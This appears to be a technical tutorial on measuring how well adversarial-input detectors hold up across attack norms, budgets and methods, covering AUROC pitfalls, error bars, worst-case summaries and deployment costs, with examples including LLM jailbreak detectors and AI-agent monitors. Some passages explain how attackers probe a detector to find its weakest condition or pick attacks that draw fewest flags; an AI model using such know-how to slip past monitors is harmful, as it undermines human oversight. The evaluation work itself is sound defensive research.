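Real scores often depart from the model. Attack scores may be more or less spread out than clean ones. If attack scores have mean m and standard deviation s, *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* gives the AUROC as Φ(m/√(1 + s²)). The detection rate becomes Φ((m − z)/s). With an AUROC of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detection rate is 75% if attack scores are twice as spread out as clean ones, and 16% if they are half as spread out.

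The scores may not follow a bell curve. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a detector called MTK on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot answer requests it should refuse. On the Llama-2 model, two kinds of jailbreak had almost the same AUROC, 0.942 for SAA and 0.936 for PAIR. At a measured false-alarm rate of 5.4%, the normal model predicts detection rates of 73% and 71%, but MTK caught 11% of the SAA prompts and 77% of the PAIR prompts.

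The SAA scores were bunched just below the threshold. Lowering the threshold until the false-alarm rate reached 7.6% raised detection from 11% to 100%, so 89% of the attacks scored within a band that held only about 2% of ordinary prompts. A tester who measures detection at a single false-alarm rate could therefore get a very low or very high result, depending on the rate chosen. Measuring at two or three rates, such as 1%, 5% and 10%, is safer, with one threshold for each rate that stays the same in every condition.

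The normal model is therefore good for a rough check, but the detection rates should come from counting flagged attacks. Colak, Mutlu and colleagues simulated skewed scores in *Comparison of Semiparametric, Parametric, and Nonparametric ROC Analysis for Continuous Diagnostic Tests* (2012). Fitting normal curves to those scores gave biased AUROC estimates at every sample size, while simple counting gave almost no bias.

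### A small fall in AUROC and a large rise in misses

Detectors of AI-generated pictures show the same problem when an attacker alters a generated picture to pass as a photograph. *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection* (Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth, 2026) reports that an attack lowered AUROC from 0.997 to 0.938, while the share of fakes that passed as real rose from 1.0% to 35.6%.

These figures are less contradictory than they look. The test set had equal numbers of real and generated pictures, so missing 35.6% of the fakes lowers accuracy by 17.8 points. Accuracy under attack was 82.0%, so false alarms account for only 0.2 of the 18 points lost, which means a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%. At such a strict threshold, the normal model with an AUROC of 0.938 predicts that the detector would catch just 32% of fakes, but it caught 64%.

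The detector used CLIP, a general-purpose image model, with one trained layer on top. The real pictures came from STL-10, a public collection of photographs, and the fakes came from the image generator Stable Diffusion. The attack could alter only a strip covering 22% of the picture's height, by at most 16/255 per value, and Budhkar and colleagues designed the changes to survive resizing and compression. They report a 95% confidence interval of 28.9% to 42.2% for the 35.6% figure, so chance cannot explain the rise from 1.0%. The interval's width implies that they tested about 200 fakes.

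The attack behind these figures is not named, but they closely match those for a single pattern added to every picture, where the detector had an AUROC of 0.923 and missed 34.5% of fakes. When the attack tailored its changes to each picture, AUROC fell to 0.705 and the detector missed 78% of fakes, so 35.6% is far from the worst case. The 88.5% accuracy reported for that stronger attack must be a mistake or come from a different set of pictures, because a detector that misses 78% of the fakes in a balanced set cannot score above 61%. STL-10 photographs are also only 96 pixels wide, and enlarging them to 224 blurs them. The detector may have partly learned to recognise that blur, and one trained on better-matched pictures might perform differently.

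The attack also targeted the detector, which makes it harsher than the fixed attacks in most of the tests above. The experiment used only one norm and one budget, so it is evidence about AUROC as a measure, not about how detection varies between norms.

*Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World* (Mavali, Ricker and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in HIVE, a commercial product. An L-infinity attack at 8/255 lowered HIVE's AUROC from 0.989 to 0.766, but its detection rate at 5% false alarms fell further, from 99% to 30%. The researchers also altered the real photographs to make them look generated. Keeping false alarms at 5% under attack therefore seems to have required a new threshold, which HIVE's customers could not have set without knowing about the attack.

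### False-alarm rate at 95% detection

A popular alternative to AUROC includes that adjustment. The tester lowers the threshold until the detector catches 95% of the attacks, then reports how many clean inputs the detector flags. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) describes this as a common measure for detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and Granese and colleagues use it in MEAD.

When the tester fixes the detection rate at 95%, the threshold depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, Granese and colleagues report that feature squeezing has an average false-alarm rate of 25% against L1 attacks that use the cross-entropy objective, and 68% against those that use Gini impurity. The Gini attacks are clearly harder to detect, but each figure comes from a different set of thresholds, and a deployer who can accept at most 5% false alarms would use none of them.

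Two attacks can have the same false-alarm rate at 95% detection but very different detection rates at the threshold the detector actually uses. Suppose clean scores follow the standard normal distribution, so a threshold of 1.645 gives 5% false alarms. In attack A, 90% of images score far above every clean image, and the other 10% have the same score distribution as clean images. In attack B, scores are normally distributed with mean 1.645 and standard deviation 1. Catching 95% of either attack requires lowering the threshold to 0, where the detector flags half of all clean images. At the 1.645 threshold, however, it catches 90.5% of attack A and 50% of attack B.

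| | False alarms at 95% detection | Detection at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 50% | 90.5% |
| Attack B | 50% | 50% |

A threshold chosen to reach a certain detection rate may not reach it on new attacks. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks caught 68% on the test data, although the detector's AUROC was 0.936.

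### How much of a difference is chance?

Each detection rate is an estimate from a limited number of images. If the detector flags a share p of n attacked images, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting this standard error when each test item is scored right or wrong. At a detection rate of 90%, the standard error is 3 percentage points with 100 images and about 0.95 points with 1,000. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it is roughly 84% to 96% with 100 images and 88% to 92% with 1,000.

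With 100 images per condition, a detector that performs equally well on two conditions could easily score 87% on one and 93% on the other. This sampling noise also inflates any measure of spread unless the tester corrects for it. Xu and colleagues had only about 50 images per attack on CIFAR-10, but the standard error for FGSM was about 6 points, far too small to explain a detection rate of 21% when other attacks were near 100%.

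The formula fails when the detector catches every attack, because it then gives a standard error of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows error bars shrinking to zero for this reason on a test with 15 questions. The Wilson interval, which most statistics packages include, avoids the problem. When a detector flags all n attacks, the interval's lower limit is n/(n + 3.84). For 50 out of 50, that is 93%, so the detector may miss a few attacks in every hundred in some of the conditions where the CIFAR-10 table shows a perfect score.

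The threshold has a sampling error too. If the tester sets it for 5% false alarms using 200 clean images, the true rate will typically be off by about 1.5 points, or 0.7 points with 1,000 images. Tehabsim and colleagues, who used 200 prompts, calculated that chance could produce a measured rate of up to about 9%. A 1% target needs even more images, because with 200 the threshold depends on the two or three highest scores.

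Some testers choose a slightly higher threshold to be confident that false alarms stay under the target rate, but the detector then catches somewhat fewer attacks. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tests monitors for AI agents. With thresholds certified for at most 5% false alarms, the monitors had false-alarm rates of 1.8% to 3.3% on one set of new requests and caught 62% to 71% of attacks.

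### Comparing conditions built from the same images

Testers usually attack the same original images in every condition. Some images are hard for the detector whatever the attack, so they tend to produce misses in several conditions at once. If a sample happens to contain many such images, all the detection rates will be low.

Much of this shared error cancels when the tester subtracts one rate from another. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

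√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r · SE₁ · SE₂),

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two rates and r is the correlation between the results on individual images. For example, suppose that an L1 attack and an L2 attack both succeed on the same 400 images.

| | Flagged under L1 | Missed under L1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged under L2 | 336 | 24 | 360 |
| Missed under L2 | 8 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 344 | 56 | 400 |

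The detection rates are 90% under L2 and 86% under L1. The results have a correlation of 0.63, so the difference of 4 points has a standard error of 1.4 points and a 95% interval from 1.3 to 6.7. The detector therefore seems to be weaker under L1. If we treated the results as independent, the standard error would be 2.3 points and the interval would run from −0.5 to 8.5, which includes zero, so we could not rule out chance.

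Correlation between conditions makes their average less precise. Ten conditions built from 100 images give 1,000 results, but less information than results from 1,000 different images. With a detection rate of 90% in every condition and a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the standard error of the average is 2.2 points, compared with 0.95 if all the results were independent. Miller found a similar effect in language-model tests with several questions about the same passage, where the correct standard error was up to three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

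The formula for a difference needs the same images in both conditions, but the sets of successfully attacked images usually overlap only in part. The paired bootstrap handles this by resampling the original images:

1. From the n original images, draw n at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each image drawn, take all its successful attacked versions, from every condition, along with their scores. If an image appears twice, count its attacks twice.
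3. Recalculate the detection rate in each condition, and the differences between conditions.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the values for each difference form its confidence interval.

Resampling the images separately for each condition would break the link between attacks on the same image and lose the gain in precision. To include the uncertainty in the threshold, the tester also resamples the clean images used to set it, and resets the threshold in every round before recalculating the detection rates. Robin and colleagues' software uses 2,000 rounds by default, but they advise 10,000 for an interval that is reliable to two significant digits. More rounds will not help with a condition that has no misses, because every resample will also have a detection rate of 100% unless the threshold changes.

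The bootstrap also does not correct for the number of comparisons. Ten conditions make 45 pairs, so about two intervals would exclude zero by chance even if the detector performed equally well in every condition. A tester who wants to single out a pair after seeing the results should use wider intervals or check the difference on new images.

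## Summarising the spread

A test with three norms, four budgets and three attack methods produces 36 detection rates. Comparing several detectors by eye from tables that size is difficult, so testers reduce each table to a few summary statistics. The detector that looks best can depend on which statistics they choose.

| Summary | What it measures | How a tester could flatter a detector |
|---|---|---|
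| Mean | Average detection rate over all conditions | Add easy conditions |
| Standard deviation | Typical distance from the mean | Prefer a detector that is poor everywhere |
| Range | Best rate minus worst rate | The same |
| Worst condition | Lowest rate in the table | Test fewer conditions |
| Low quantile | The rate that, say, 90% of conditions exceed | Add easy conditions |
| Curve | Detection rate at each budget | Leave out small budgets, or reset the threshold at each one |
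| Per-input worst case | Share of images on which the detector flags every successful attack | Use fewer or weaker attacks |

The MEAD results of Granese and colleagues on CIFAR-10 are a good running example. They are AUROCs (in percent, where 50 is chance) rather than detection rates at a fixed threshold. The scores below cover attacks that use the cross-entropy objective and attacks that offer no choice of objective. Each norm's score is an average over its budgets and attacks. The "no norm" attack rotates and shifts the image.

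| | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | No norm | Mean | Standard deviation | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 92.8 | 87.4 | 73.0 | 62.7 | 79.0 | 11.9 | 62.7 |
| LID | 69.6 | 73.7 | 75.7 | 88.0 | 76.8 | 6.9 | 69.6 |

Feature squeezing has the higher mean, but LID is more even and has the better worst group.

### Mean and standard deviation

The mean is the right summary if the deployer knows how often each kind of attack will occur and weights the conditions accordingly. Without that knowledge, a mean can hide very poor performance in one condition. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) tested 16 classifiers built to resist attacks, using nine attack types at 20 strengths each. They scored each classifier's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a classifier trained against that particular attack. The highest average score was 67.8%, but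 the highest worst-case score was 3.3%. When they trained a classifier for longer, its average score generally rose but its worst-case score fell, because it became worse at resisting one type of warping.

The standard deviation has a different fault, which is that unusually good scores raise it just as unusually bad ones do. Suppose LID scored 73.0 instead of 88.0 on rotated and shifted images. Its standard deviation would fall from 6.9 to 2.2 and its range from 18.4 to 6.1, so it would look much more even without having improved on any attack.

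A detector that is close to guessing can therefore do very well on this measure. *Towards Benchmarking and Evaluating Deepfake Detection* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2022) compared 11 detectors of manipulated faces under five kinds of distortion, such as blur and compression. It measured robustness by the standard deviation of AUROC across the distortions, and Xception came out best at 1.36 points. But Xception averaged only 55.9% on the undistorted version of the same test set, so distortion could not make it much worse.

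One fix is to average only the shortfalls below a required score. With a required score of 80, the average shortfall is 5.3 points for LID and 6.1 for feature squeezing. Lowering LID's best score to 73.0 would raise its average shortfall to 7.0, as it should. The tester has to choose the required score before seeing the results, because otherwise they could choose one that favours a particular detector.

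### Worst condition and low quantiles

If attackers can choose among the tested conditions and know where the detector is weakest, the figure that matters is the detection rate in that condition. However, the lowest measured rate tends to fall as the tester adds conditions, even for a perfectly even detector. For example, if a detector's true detection rate is 90% in every condition and the tester uses 100 different images for each, chance variation will tend to push the lowest measured rate further below 90% as conditions are added.

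| Number of conditions | Lowest measured rate, on average |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 86.5% |
| 10 | about 85.4% |
| 20 | about 84.4% |
| 50 | about 83.3% |

Chance alone produces these drops, and they are smaller if all conditions use the same images. The remedy is to find the worst condition on one set of images and measure it again on another. In this example, the second measurement would average 90%.

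Larger tests also find more real weaknesses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives the chance that the worst of n randomly drawn queries exceeds a risk threshold as 1 − Pⁿ, where P is the chance that a single query stays at or below it. The same formula applies to attack conditions. If 5% of all conditions would defeat a detector, a random sample of 10 has a 40% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 60 has a 95% chance. A worst-condition figure therefore needs to be reported with the number of conditions tested, and a fair comparison between detectors uses the same list of conditions.

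Results from the tested attack conditions may not predict results on untested ones, because testers pick the conditions by hand and a new attack may be unlike any of them. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates for language models, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, but its method needs test queries that resemble a random draw from real use.

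Averaging within groups can also hide weak conditions. LID's worst group averages an AUROC of 69.6, but its AUROC at the smallest L-infinity budget is 55.5. The lowest single result for feature squeezing is 62.7. LID therefore has the worse single result, even though it beats feature squeezing when they are compared by worst group.

A low quantile of the detection rates, such as the 10th percentile, depends less on one unlucky measurement than the minimum does, but a tester can raise it by adding easy conditions. Suppose a detector catches 20% of attacks in three of 15 conditions and 95% in the rest. The 10th percentile is 20%. Adding 30 more conditions with 95% detection raises it to 95%, though an attacker could still use the original three. A low quantile makes more sense when the conditions are a random sample from a defined population, such as randomly drawn budgets and attack settings.

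### Curves of detection against budget

Plotting a separate curve for each norm and attack method shows detail that a single number leaves out. For example, one curve can show the AUROCs for PGD under L1 with the cross-entropy objective at each attack strength.

| L1 budget | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | 76.5 | 88.3 | 93.6 | 96.3 | 97.6 | 98.3 | 99.0 |
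| LID | 66.2 | 62.3 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 70.7 | 76.1 | 84.6 |

Feature squeezing improves steadily, whereas LID is weakest at a budget of 15 and recovers slowly. LID's L1 average of 69.6 does not show that dip.

The budget at which a curve starts matters a great deal. A plot of the L2 results in *USAD* that began at the large budgets would show a flat line near 100% for the USAD detector. It would leave out the smaller budgets, where the USAD detector is well ahead of an older detector called SAMMD.

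A detector can also achieve a flat curve by raising more false alarms. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, two detectors catch every attack on MNIST at every budget tested. Their false-alarm rate stays under 3% for budgets up to 0.2, then climbs to about 17% at 1.0 and 80% at 3.0. Clean images don't change with the attacker's budget, so the detectors' settings must have changed between budgets. A fair curve uses the same setting at every budget.

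### Scoring each image by its worst attack

All the summaries so far start from a separate detection rate for each condition. MEAD instead asks whether a detector catches every attack made from the same image. For one norm and one budget, it works like this:

1. Attack each test image with every available combination of method and objective.
2. Discard the altered images that fail to fool the classifier.
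3. Count the original image as a true positive if the detector flags all the remaining altered versions, and as a false negative if it misses any of them.
4. Count each unaltered image as a false positive if the detector flags it, and as a true negative if not.

Repeating steps 3 and 4 at every threshold gives an AUROC. An equivalent and simpler method is to give each image the lowest score among its successful attacks, then calculate AUROC as usual.

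The written description is a better guide for implementation than the printed formula. Taken literally, the formula counts an image as a true positive only if every attack both fools the classifier and is detected. But Granese and colleagues give an example with one failed attack and three detected ones, and they count the image as a true positive.

They tested five detectors on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, with the four objectives described earlier. The classifiers were a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and a small convolutional network for MNIST. The detectors were feature squeezing, MagNet, LID, KD-BU and NSS, which looks for disturbances in the statistical patterns that natural images share. LID, KD-BU and NSS learn from examples of attacks, and here all three were trained on PGD under L-infinity at a single budget, 0.03125. The table gives each detector's AUROC under the per-input rule, averaged over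 L1, L2, L-infinity and the attack without a norm.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| NSS | 71.8 | 90.7 |
| Feature squeezing | 66.4 | 72.8 |
| MagNet | 64.6 | 93.4 |
| LID | 64.0 | 85.4 |
| KD-BU | 53.0 | 51.5 |

On CIFAR-10, even NSS would flag 66% of clean images at the thresholds needed to catch 95% of attacks. KD-BU is barely better than chance on either dataset.

These averages still overstate how well a detector would perform against an attacker who can switch norms. MEAD applies its strict rule within each norm and budget, then averages the results, so an image that the detector fails on under L-infinity can still count as a success under L1.

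The rule also makes norms hard to compare. Each image is subject to up to four attacks per budget under L1, but 12 or 13 under L-infinity. Granese and colleagues acknowledge that more attacks mean more chances for one to evade detection. A low L-infinity score under this rule is therefore weak evidence that attacks under that norm are inherently harder to detect.

### Why feature squeezing misses Gini attacks

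Under L1, feature squeezing averages about 93 against attacks with any of the other three objectives, but 73.5 against Gini attacks. Granese and colleagues attribute this gap to Gini attacks lying near the decision boundary, where detectors not trained on attacks easily misclassify images as natural.

The way feature squeezing works supports this. Suppose it simplifies a picture and adds up the absolute changes in the class probabilities. A cross-entropy attack can push the wrong class to nearly 100%. If simplifying the picture moves all the probability back to the true class, the changes add up to almost 2. A Gini attack leaves the classifier split about evenly between two classes, so the same recovery produces a total change of only about 1.

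As the L1 budget grows from 5 to 40, the false-alarm rate needed to catch 95% of cross-entropy attacks falls from 67% to 5%, but for Gini attacks it falls only from 78% to 68%. LID, by contrast, does best against Gini attacks, scoring 93.3 at a budget of 40, compared with about 84 or 85 against the others.

### Five summaries, four winners

The per-input rule reverses the comparison between feature squeezing and LID again. LID was ahead on worst group and standard deviation, but under this rule feature squeezing has a higher average (66.4 against 64.0), a lower standard deviation (9.4 against 14.6) and a slightly better worst group (52.7 against 50.8).

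With all five detectors, the choice of summary matters even more. The first four columns use the cross-entropy results.

| Detector | Mean | Standard deviation | Worst group | Worst single result | Per-input worst case, mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature squeezing | **79.0** | 11.9 | 62.7 | **62.7** | 66.4 |
| LID | 76.8 | 6.9 | **69.6** | 55.5 | 64.0 |
| NSS | 75.4 | 8.4 | 67.4 | 9.4 | **71.8** |
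| KD-BU | 68.0 | **2.9** | 64.8 | 47.8 | 53.0 |
| MagNet | 65.3 | 14.3 | 49.8 | 42.6 | 64.6 |

KD-BU is by far the most even detector by standard deviation, but it ranks last under the per-input rule. NSS ranks first under that rule despite scoring 9.4 at one L-infinity budget, where it nearly always rated attacks as *less* suspicious than clean images. Its good results elsewhere raised its average. Reporting any one of these columns alone could mislead readers, even if the figures are accurate.

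### How far a joint score can fall

Separate detection rates limit the per-input worst case but do not determine it. Suppose five attacks succeed on every image, and the detector catches each attack on 90% of images. If it misses the same 10% for every attack, it catches all five on 90% of images. If it misses a different 10% for each attack, with no overlap, it catches all five on only 50%. If the misses are independent, the share is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

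In general, with detection rates p₁ to pₖ for k attacks that all succeed on the same images, the joint rate lies between

max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)) and the smallest pᵢ.

More attacks widen the gap. If a detector catches each of 12 attacks 90% of the time, the joint rate could be anywhere from 0% to 90%, and would be 28% if the misses were independent.

Real detectors fall at different points in this range. MagNet's CIFAR-10 scores under the per-input rule are mostly close to its scores against the hardest single objective, which suggests that it misses the same images each time. LID's errors seem much more scattered. At an L1 budget of 40, it scores at least 83.8 against each objective separately but 54.9 against all four together. The joint score can't be worked out from the separate scores, so it has to be computed from the image-level results.

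The per-input worst case is appropriate when an attacker can try several attacks on the same image and keep whichever one passes. It is too pessimistic when the attacker gets a single attempt and cannot predict the detector's response.

### Removing sampling noise from the spread

Sampling noise inflates the spread between conditions. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied this problem for models whose accuracy differs between groups of people. They found that the range, the largest deviation from the mean, the mean absolute deviation and the variance all come out too high on average. For the variance there is a simple correction:

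corrected variance = observed variance − average squared standard error,

with negative results set to zero. The observed variance here divides by the number of conditions minus one.

If the earlier detector that catches 90% of attacks in every condition is tested on 100 different images each time, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3 points. The correction removes this on average. It changes little when the differences between conditions are large. The eleven CIFAR-10 detection rates for feature squeezing given earlier, which run from 21% to 100%, have a standard deviation of 25.1 points, and the corrected figure is 24.8 with about 50 images per attack.

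The formula assumes that each group contains different people, but attack conditions usually share the same original images. If the standard errors are similar and each pair of errors has correlation r, the tester should subtract only (1 − r) times the average squared standard error. Subtracting all of it would make the detector look too even.

Bootstrap intervals for the variance need a further correction because resampling adds noise to that already in the data. For a rate p measured on n items, Lum and colleagues subtract 2p(1 − p)/n − p(1 − p)/n², which is nearly twice the usual correction. In their simulation of 100 equally sized groups with identical true performance, the ordinary 95% intervals never contained the true variance of zero, even with the usual correction, while the doubly corrected intervals contained it 99.7% of the time. The double correction also assumes separate samples,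 so a tester using shared images would need to adapt it.

### Splitting the variance by norm, strength and method

A single figure for the spread doesn't show whether it comes from attack strength or norm, but a table of detection rates for every norm at every strength does. The tester should match the strengths across norms, for example by attack success rate.

| | Weak | Medium | Strong | Mean |
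|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 61% | 80% | 90% | 77% |
| L2 | 79% | 88% | 94% | 87% |
| L-infinity | 85% | 90% | 98% | 91% |
| Mean | 75% | 86% | 94% | 85% |

The norm means differ from the overall mean by −8, +2 and +6 points, and the average of the squared differences is 34.7. The strength means differ by −10, +1 and +9 points, with an average square of 60.7. Adding both effects to the overall mean predicts a rate of 85 − 8 − 10 = 67% for weak L1 attacks, but the actual rate is 61%. Such leftover differences are the interaction between norm and strength, and their average square is 9.8. Strength therefore accounts for 58% of the variance, norm for 33% and their interaction for 9%.

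With 100 different images in each cell, sampling noise alone would contribute about 5.2 of the interaction's 9.8, compared with 1.3 with 400 images. Small interactions are the hardest to distinguish from this noise.

The attack method can be a third factor if each method works under every norm. PGD does, but FGSM in its usual form is designed for L-infinity. A tester who uses different methods for different norms cannot tell whether a difference in performance comes from the norm or the method.

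The random seed used to build the detector also belongs in the table. Tehabsim and colleagues rebuilt the jailbreak detector MTK with different sets of reference prompts, keeping the test prompts fixed. On the Mistral model, its detection rate for SAA jailbreaks ranged from 0% to 100%. In a related experiment with 50 seeds, the median detection rate was 30%, but the seed in the released settings gave 100%. That seed ranked first by mean AUROC for three of the four language models and second for the other.

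Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, shows how to separate seeds from other sources of variation. The experiment concerned game-playing agents tested on different maps, but the method carries over if attack conditions take the place of maps. Each result is

y = μ + seed + condition + (seed × condition) + noise.

The seed × condition term covers cases where rebuilding the detector changes which attacks it finds hard. To separate it from noise, the tester needs repeated measurements, such as fresh batches of images. With S seeds, C conditions and R repeats, the variances are

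- noise: MS(noise)
- seed × condition: (MS(seed × condition) − MS(noise)) / R
- seed: (MS(seed) − MS(seed × condition)) / (C × R)
- condition: (MS(condition) − MS(seed × condition)) / (S × R),

where MS is the mean square that any standard analysis of variance prints for each source.

Reveron-Fonseca also found that about ten pairs of training runs were enough to detect a 10-point difference in success rate. A yes-or-no verdict on whether each agent had learned the task was 76% evaluation noise and would have needed about a hundred pairs. Turning detection rates into passes and fails too early, for example by counting the conditions in which a detector "passes" at 90%, could waste information in the same way.

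Estimated variances are sometimes negative. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) sets these to zero and identifies them in the results, because a negative estimate means the test could not separate the factor from noise, not that the factor has no effect.

Estimates from small designs are also very imprecise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated how well differences between five language models would hold up on other benchmarks and with other supporting software. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. A detector test with three norms has even fewer levels, and those norms are not a random sample. The percentages are better treated as a description of the tested conditions than as an estimate for attacks in general.

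### Does MultiRobustBench's stability measure carry over?

Dai and colleagues proposed a stability constant to measure how abruptly a classifier's accuracy changes between attacks of similar strength. It is the largest value of

|accuracy on attack 1 − accuracy on attack 2| / |strength of attack 1 − strength of attack 2|,

where attack 1 is one the classifier trained on, attack 2 can be any attack in the test, and their strengths differ by at most 3 percentage points. Strength here is the error rate of a standard classifier trained specifically against that attack.

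The published values range from 1.75 to 5,823, partly because the measure divides the difference in accuracy between two attacks by the difference in their strengths. When the strengths are almost equal, the result can be very large. A value of 5,823 could come from a 58-point difference in accuracy between attacks whose strengths differ by a hundredth of a point. Training on fewer attacks also leaves fewer pairs to compare. The classifier that scored 1.75 was trained on only 0.55% of the attacks in the test, whereas the one that scored 5,823 was trained on 11.6%.

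The measure is hard to apply to detectors for two reasons. Feature squeezing and MagNet don't train on attacks, so they have no attack 1. The strength scale is also wrong for detectors, because an attack that is hard for a classifier to resist may be easy to detect, especially if it makes large changes to the input.

Checking neighbouring conditions is still useful, and a simple replacement is the largest change in detection rate between neighbouring budgets, for the same norm and attack method. For LID against PGD under L2, the largest step in AUROC is 19.9 points, from 66.1 at a budget of 0.5 to 86.0 at 1. A step that large is a good reason to test budgets in between. The result depends on how closely the tester spaced the budgets, so comparisons between detectors need the same spacing.

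Dai and colleagues' other measure, which divides each score by the best known score for that attack, is easier to transfer. It helps to distinguish a poor detector from an attack that defeats every detector. But a detector that misses 80% of an attack's examples still gets a perfect score if no known detector does better.

### A minimum set to report

A short report can avoid most of these problems with five items, all measured at one fixed threshold:

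1. The detection rate in every condition, with its interval and number of images, plus a curve against budget for each norm and method. Readers can then calculate any other summary themselves.
2. The mean for each norm, and an overall mean that gives each norm equal weight. Otherwise, the norm with the most attack methods dominates.
3. The worst condition, measured again on new images, with the number of conditions tested.
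4. The per-input worst case over a stated list of attacks, with the number of attacks per image. If the attacker could switch norms and budgets, the list should include all of them.
5. The measured false-alarm rate.

The standard deviation can go next to the mean as a description, after correction for noise, but it should not rank detectors.

If the detector depends on a random seed, the tester should build it with several seeds, calculate the summaries for each version, and report their range. A deployer runs one version and needs to know how bad its worst condition is likely to be. Averaging each condition over the seeds first can hide a weakness that affects different conditions in different versions. In Tehabsim and colleagues' test, every version of MTK caught fewer than 20% of the prompts in at least one sizeable family of jailbreaks.

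## Working out what the weak spots cost in deployment

The harm from an attack condition that a detector handles poorly depends on how often attackers use it. For example, two hypothetical detectors, A and B, might face five attack conditions in which every attack fools the classifier.

| | Detection rate, conditions 1 to 4 | Detection rate, condition 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 99% | 60% | 91.2% |
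| Detector B | 88% | 88% | 88% |

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts, 200 in each condition. A misses two in each of the first four conditions and 80 in the fifth, or 88 in total. B misses 120, so A is the better detector. If every attacker knows about condition 5 and uses only that one, A misses 400 and B still misses 120.

It doesn't take many informed attackers to reverse the ranking. Let s be the share of attempts by people who know about condition 5 and always use it, while everyone else spreads their attempts evenly. The share of attacks that A misses is then

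8.8% × (1 − s) + 40% × s,

which reaches B's 12% when s is about 10%.

An attacker who knows nothing about A can also find the weak condition in a few attempts. They can pick conditions at random until an attack passes, then repeat the condition that worked. The first pass takes about 11 attempts on average (1/0.088), and 91% of the time it comes from condition 5 (80 of every 88 misses). Over 100 attempts, this attacker gets about 33 attacks past A and 12 past B.

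These figures assume that the attacker sees the result of each attempt and that the operator never blocks anyone. If the operator blocked each account at its third flag, 76% of these attackers would lose their account before getting anything past A, though they might open another.

### When to use the average and when to use the minimum

The average is the right measure when attackers haven't chosen their attacks with this detector in mind, such as when they reuse altered images that someone else made to beat a different company's filter. The weighting still matters, though. If a popular attack tool produces condition 5 by default and accounts for 70% of attacks, A's detection rate is 72% rather than 91.2%, even though no attacker targeted A.

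The minimum is the right measure when attackers can probe the detector, buy a copy of it or read its test results. Many services face both kinds of attacker, and the formula above covers them if the deployer can roughly estimate s. When that estimate could easily be wrong by ten percentage points, B is the safer choice. At worst, B misses 120 of every 1,000 attempts while A misses 400, and in the favourable case B misses only 32 more than A.

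### Counting attacks that fool the classifier and pass the detector

So far every attack has fooled the classifier. Weak attacks often don't, and a low detection rate does little harm in a condition where attacks rarely work. The undetected success rate takes this into account. It is the share of all attempted inputs on which the attack both fools the classifier and passes the detector:

undetected success rate = share that fool the classifier × share of those that the detector misses.

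Here is an invented detector at three attack strengths.

| Strength | Fool the classifier | Missed by the detector | Undetected success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Medium | 70% | 30% | 21% |
| Strong | 100% | 2% | 2% |

The detection rate is lowest for weak attacks, at 40%, but medium attacks do more than three times as much damage, so a tester who looked only for the lowest detection rate would work on the wrong condition. A tester who tried only the weakest and strongest attacks would miss this peak in damage and conclude that at most 6% of attempts succeed. The peak is even higher for a detector such as MagNet, whose detection rate can dip at medium strengths.

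Because the result is a share of all attempted inputs, conditions stay comparable even when different numbers of attacks succeed in each.

This measure is appropriate when the attacker needs one particular picture to get through. It overstates the detector's performance when the attacker has many interchangeable pictures and a copy of the classifier, because the attacker can then discard the pictures that don't fool the classifier before submitting any. An attacker starting with 1,000 pictures would see the following results.

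| Strength | Submitted | Pass | Flagged | Flags per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.7 |
| Medium | 700 | 210 | 490 | 2.3 |
| Strong | 1,000 | 20 | 980 | 49 |

Medium attacks still get the most pictures through. But an attacker who has plenty of pictures and worries about being blocked would choose weak attacks, which draw the fewest flags per success. For that attacker, the relevant figure is the 60% miss rate, and the weak condition isn't harmless.

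### A detector that improved as attacks got stronger

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, tested a detector whose detection rate rose as attacks became more effective. The detector adds random noise to a picture and records how the logits change. They tend to stay fairly stable if the picture is ordinary, and to move back towards the true class if it has been attacked. Roth and colleagues set the thresholds to keep false alarms at around 1%, and added a component that guesses the true class, so the system can correct a label as well as flag it.

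The strength of PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 was varied by changing either the L-infinity budget or q, the probability of keeping each pixel value's alteration rather than resetting it to zero. As either increased, the classifier on its own became less accurate, but the detection rate rose fast enough for the corrected labels to make up for the loss across the whole range.

An attack with a budget of 8/255 cut a seven-layer classifier's accuracy from 93.8% to 3.9%. The detector flagged 95.0% of the attacked images and 0.8% of clean ones, and correction raised accuracy to 89.5%. The attack fooled the classifier on roughly 96% of the images it had labelled correctly, and the detector missed about one in twenty attacked images, so the undetected success rate was about 5%.

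This is good evidence that a low detection rate on weak attacks can be harmless, but the recovery in accuracy depends on correcting labels. A detector that only raises flags would leave the operator to deal with every flagged picture.

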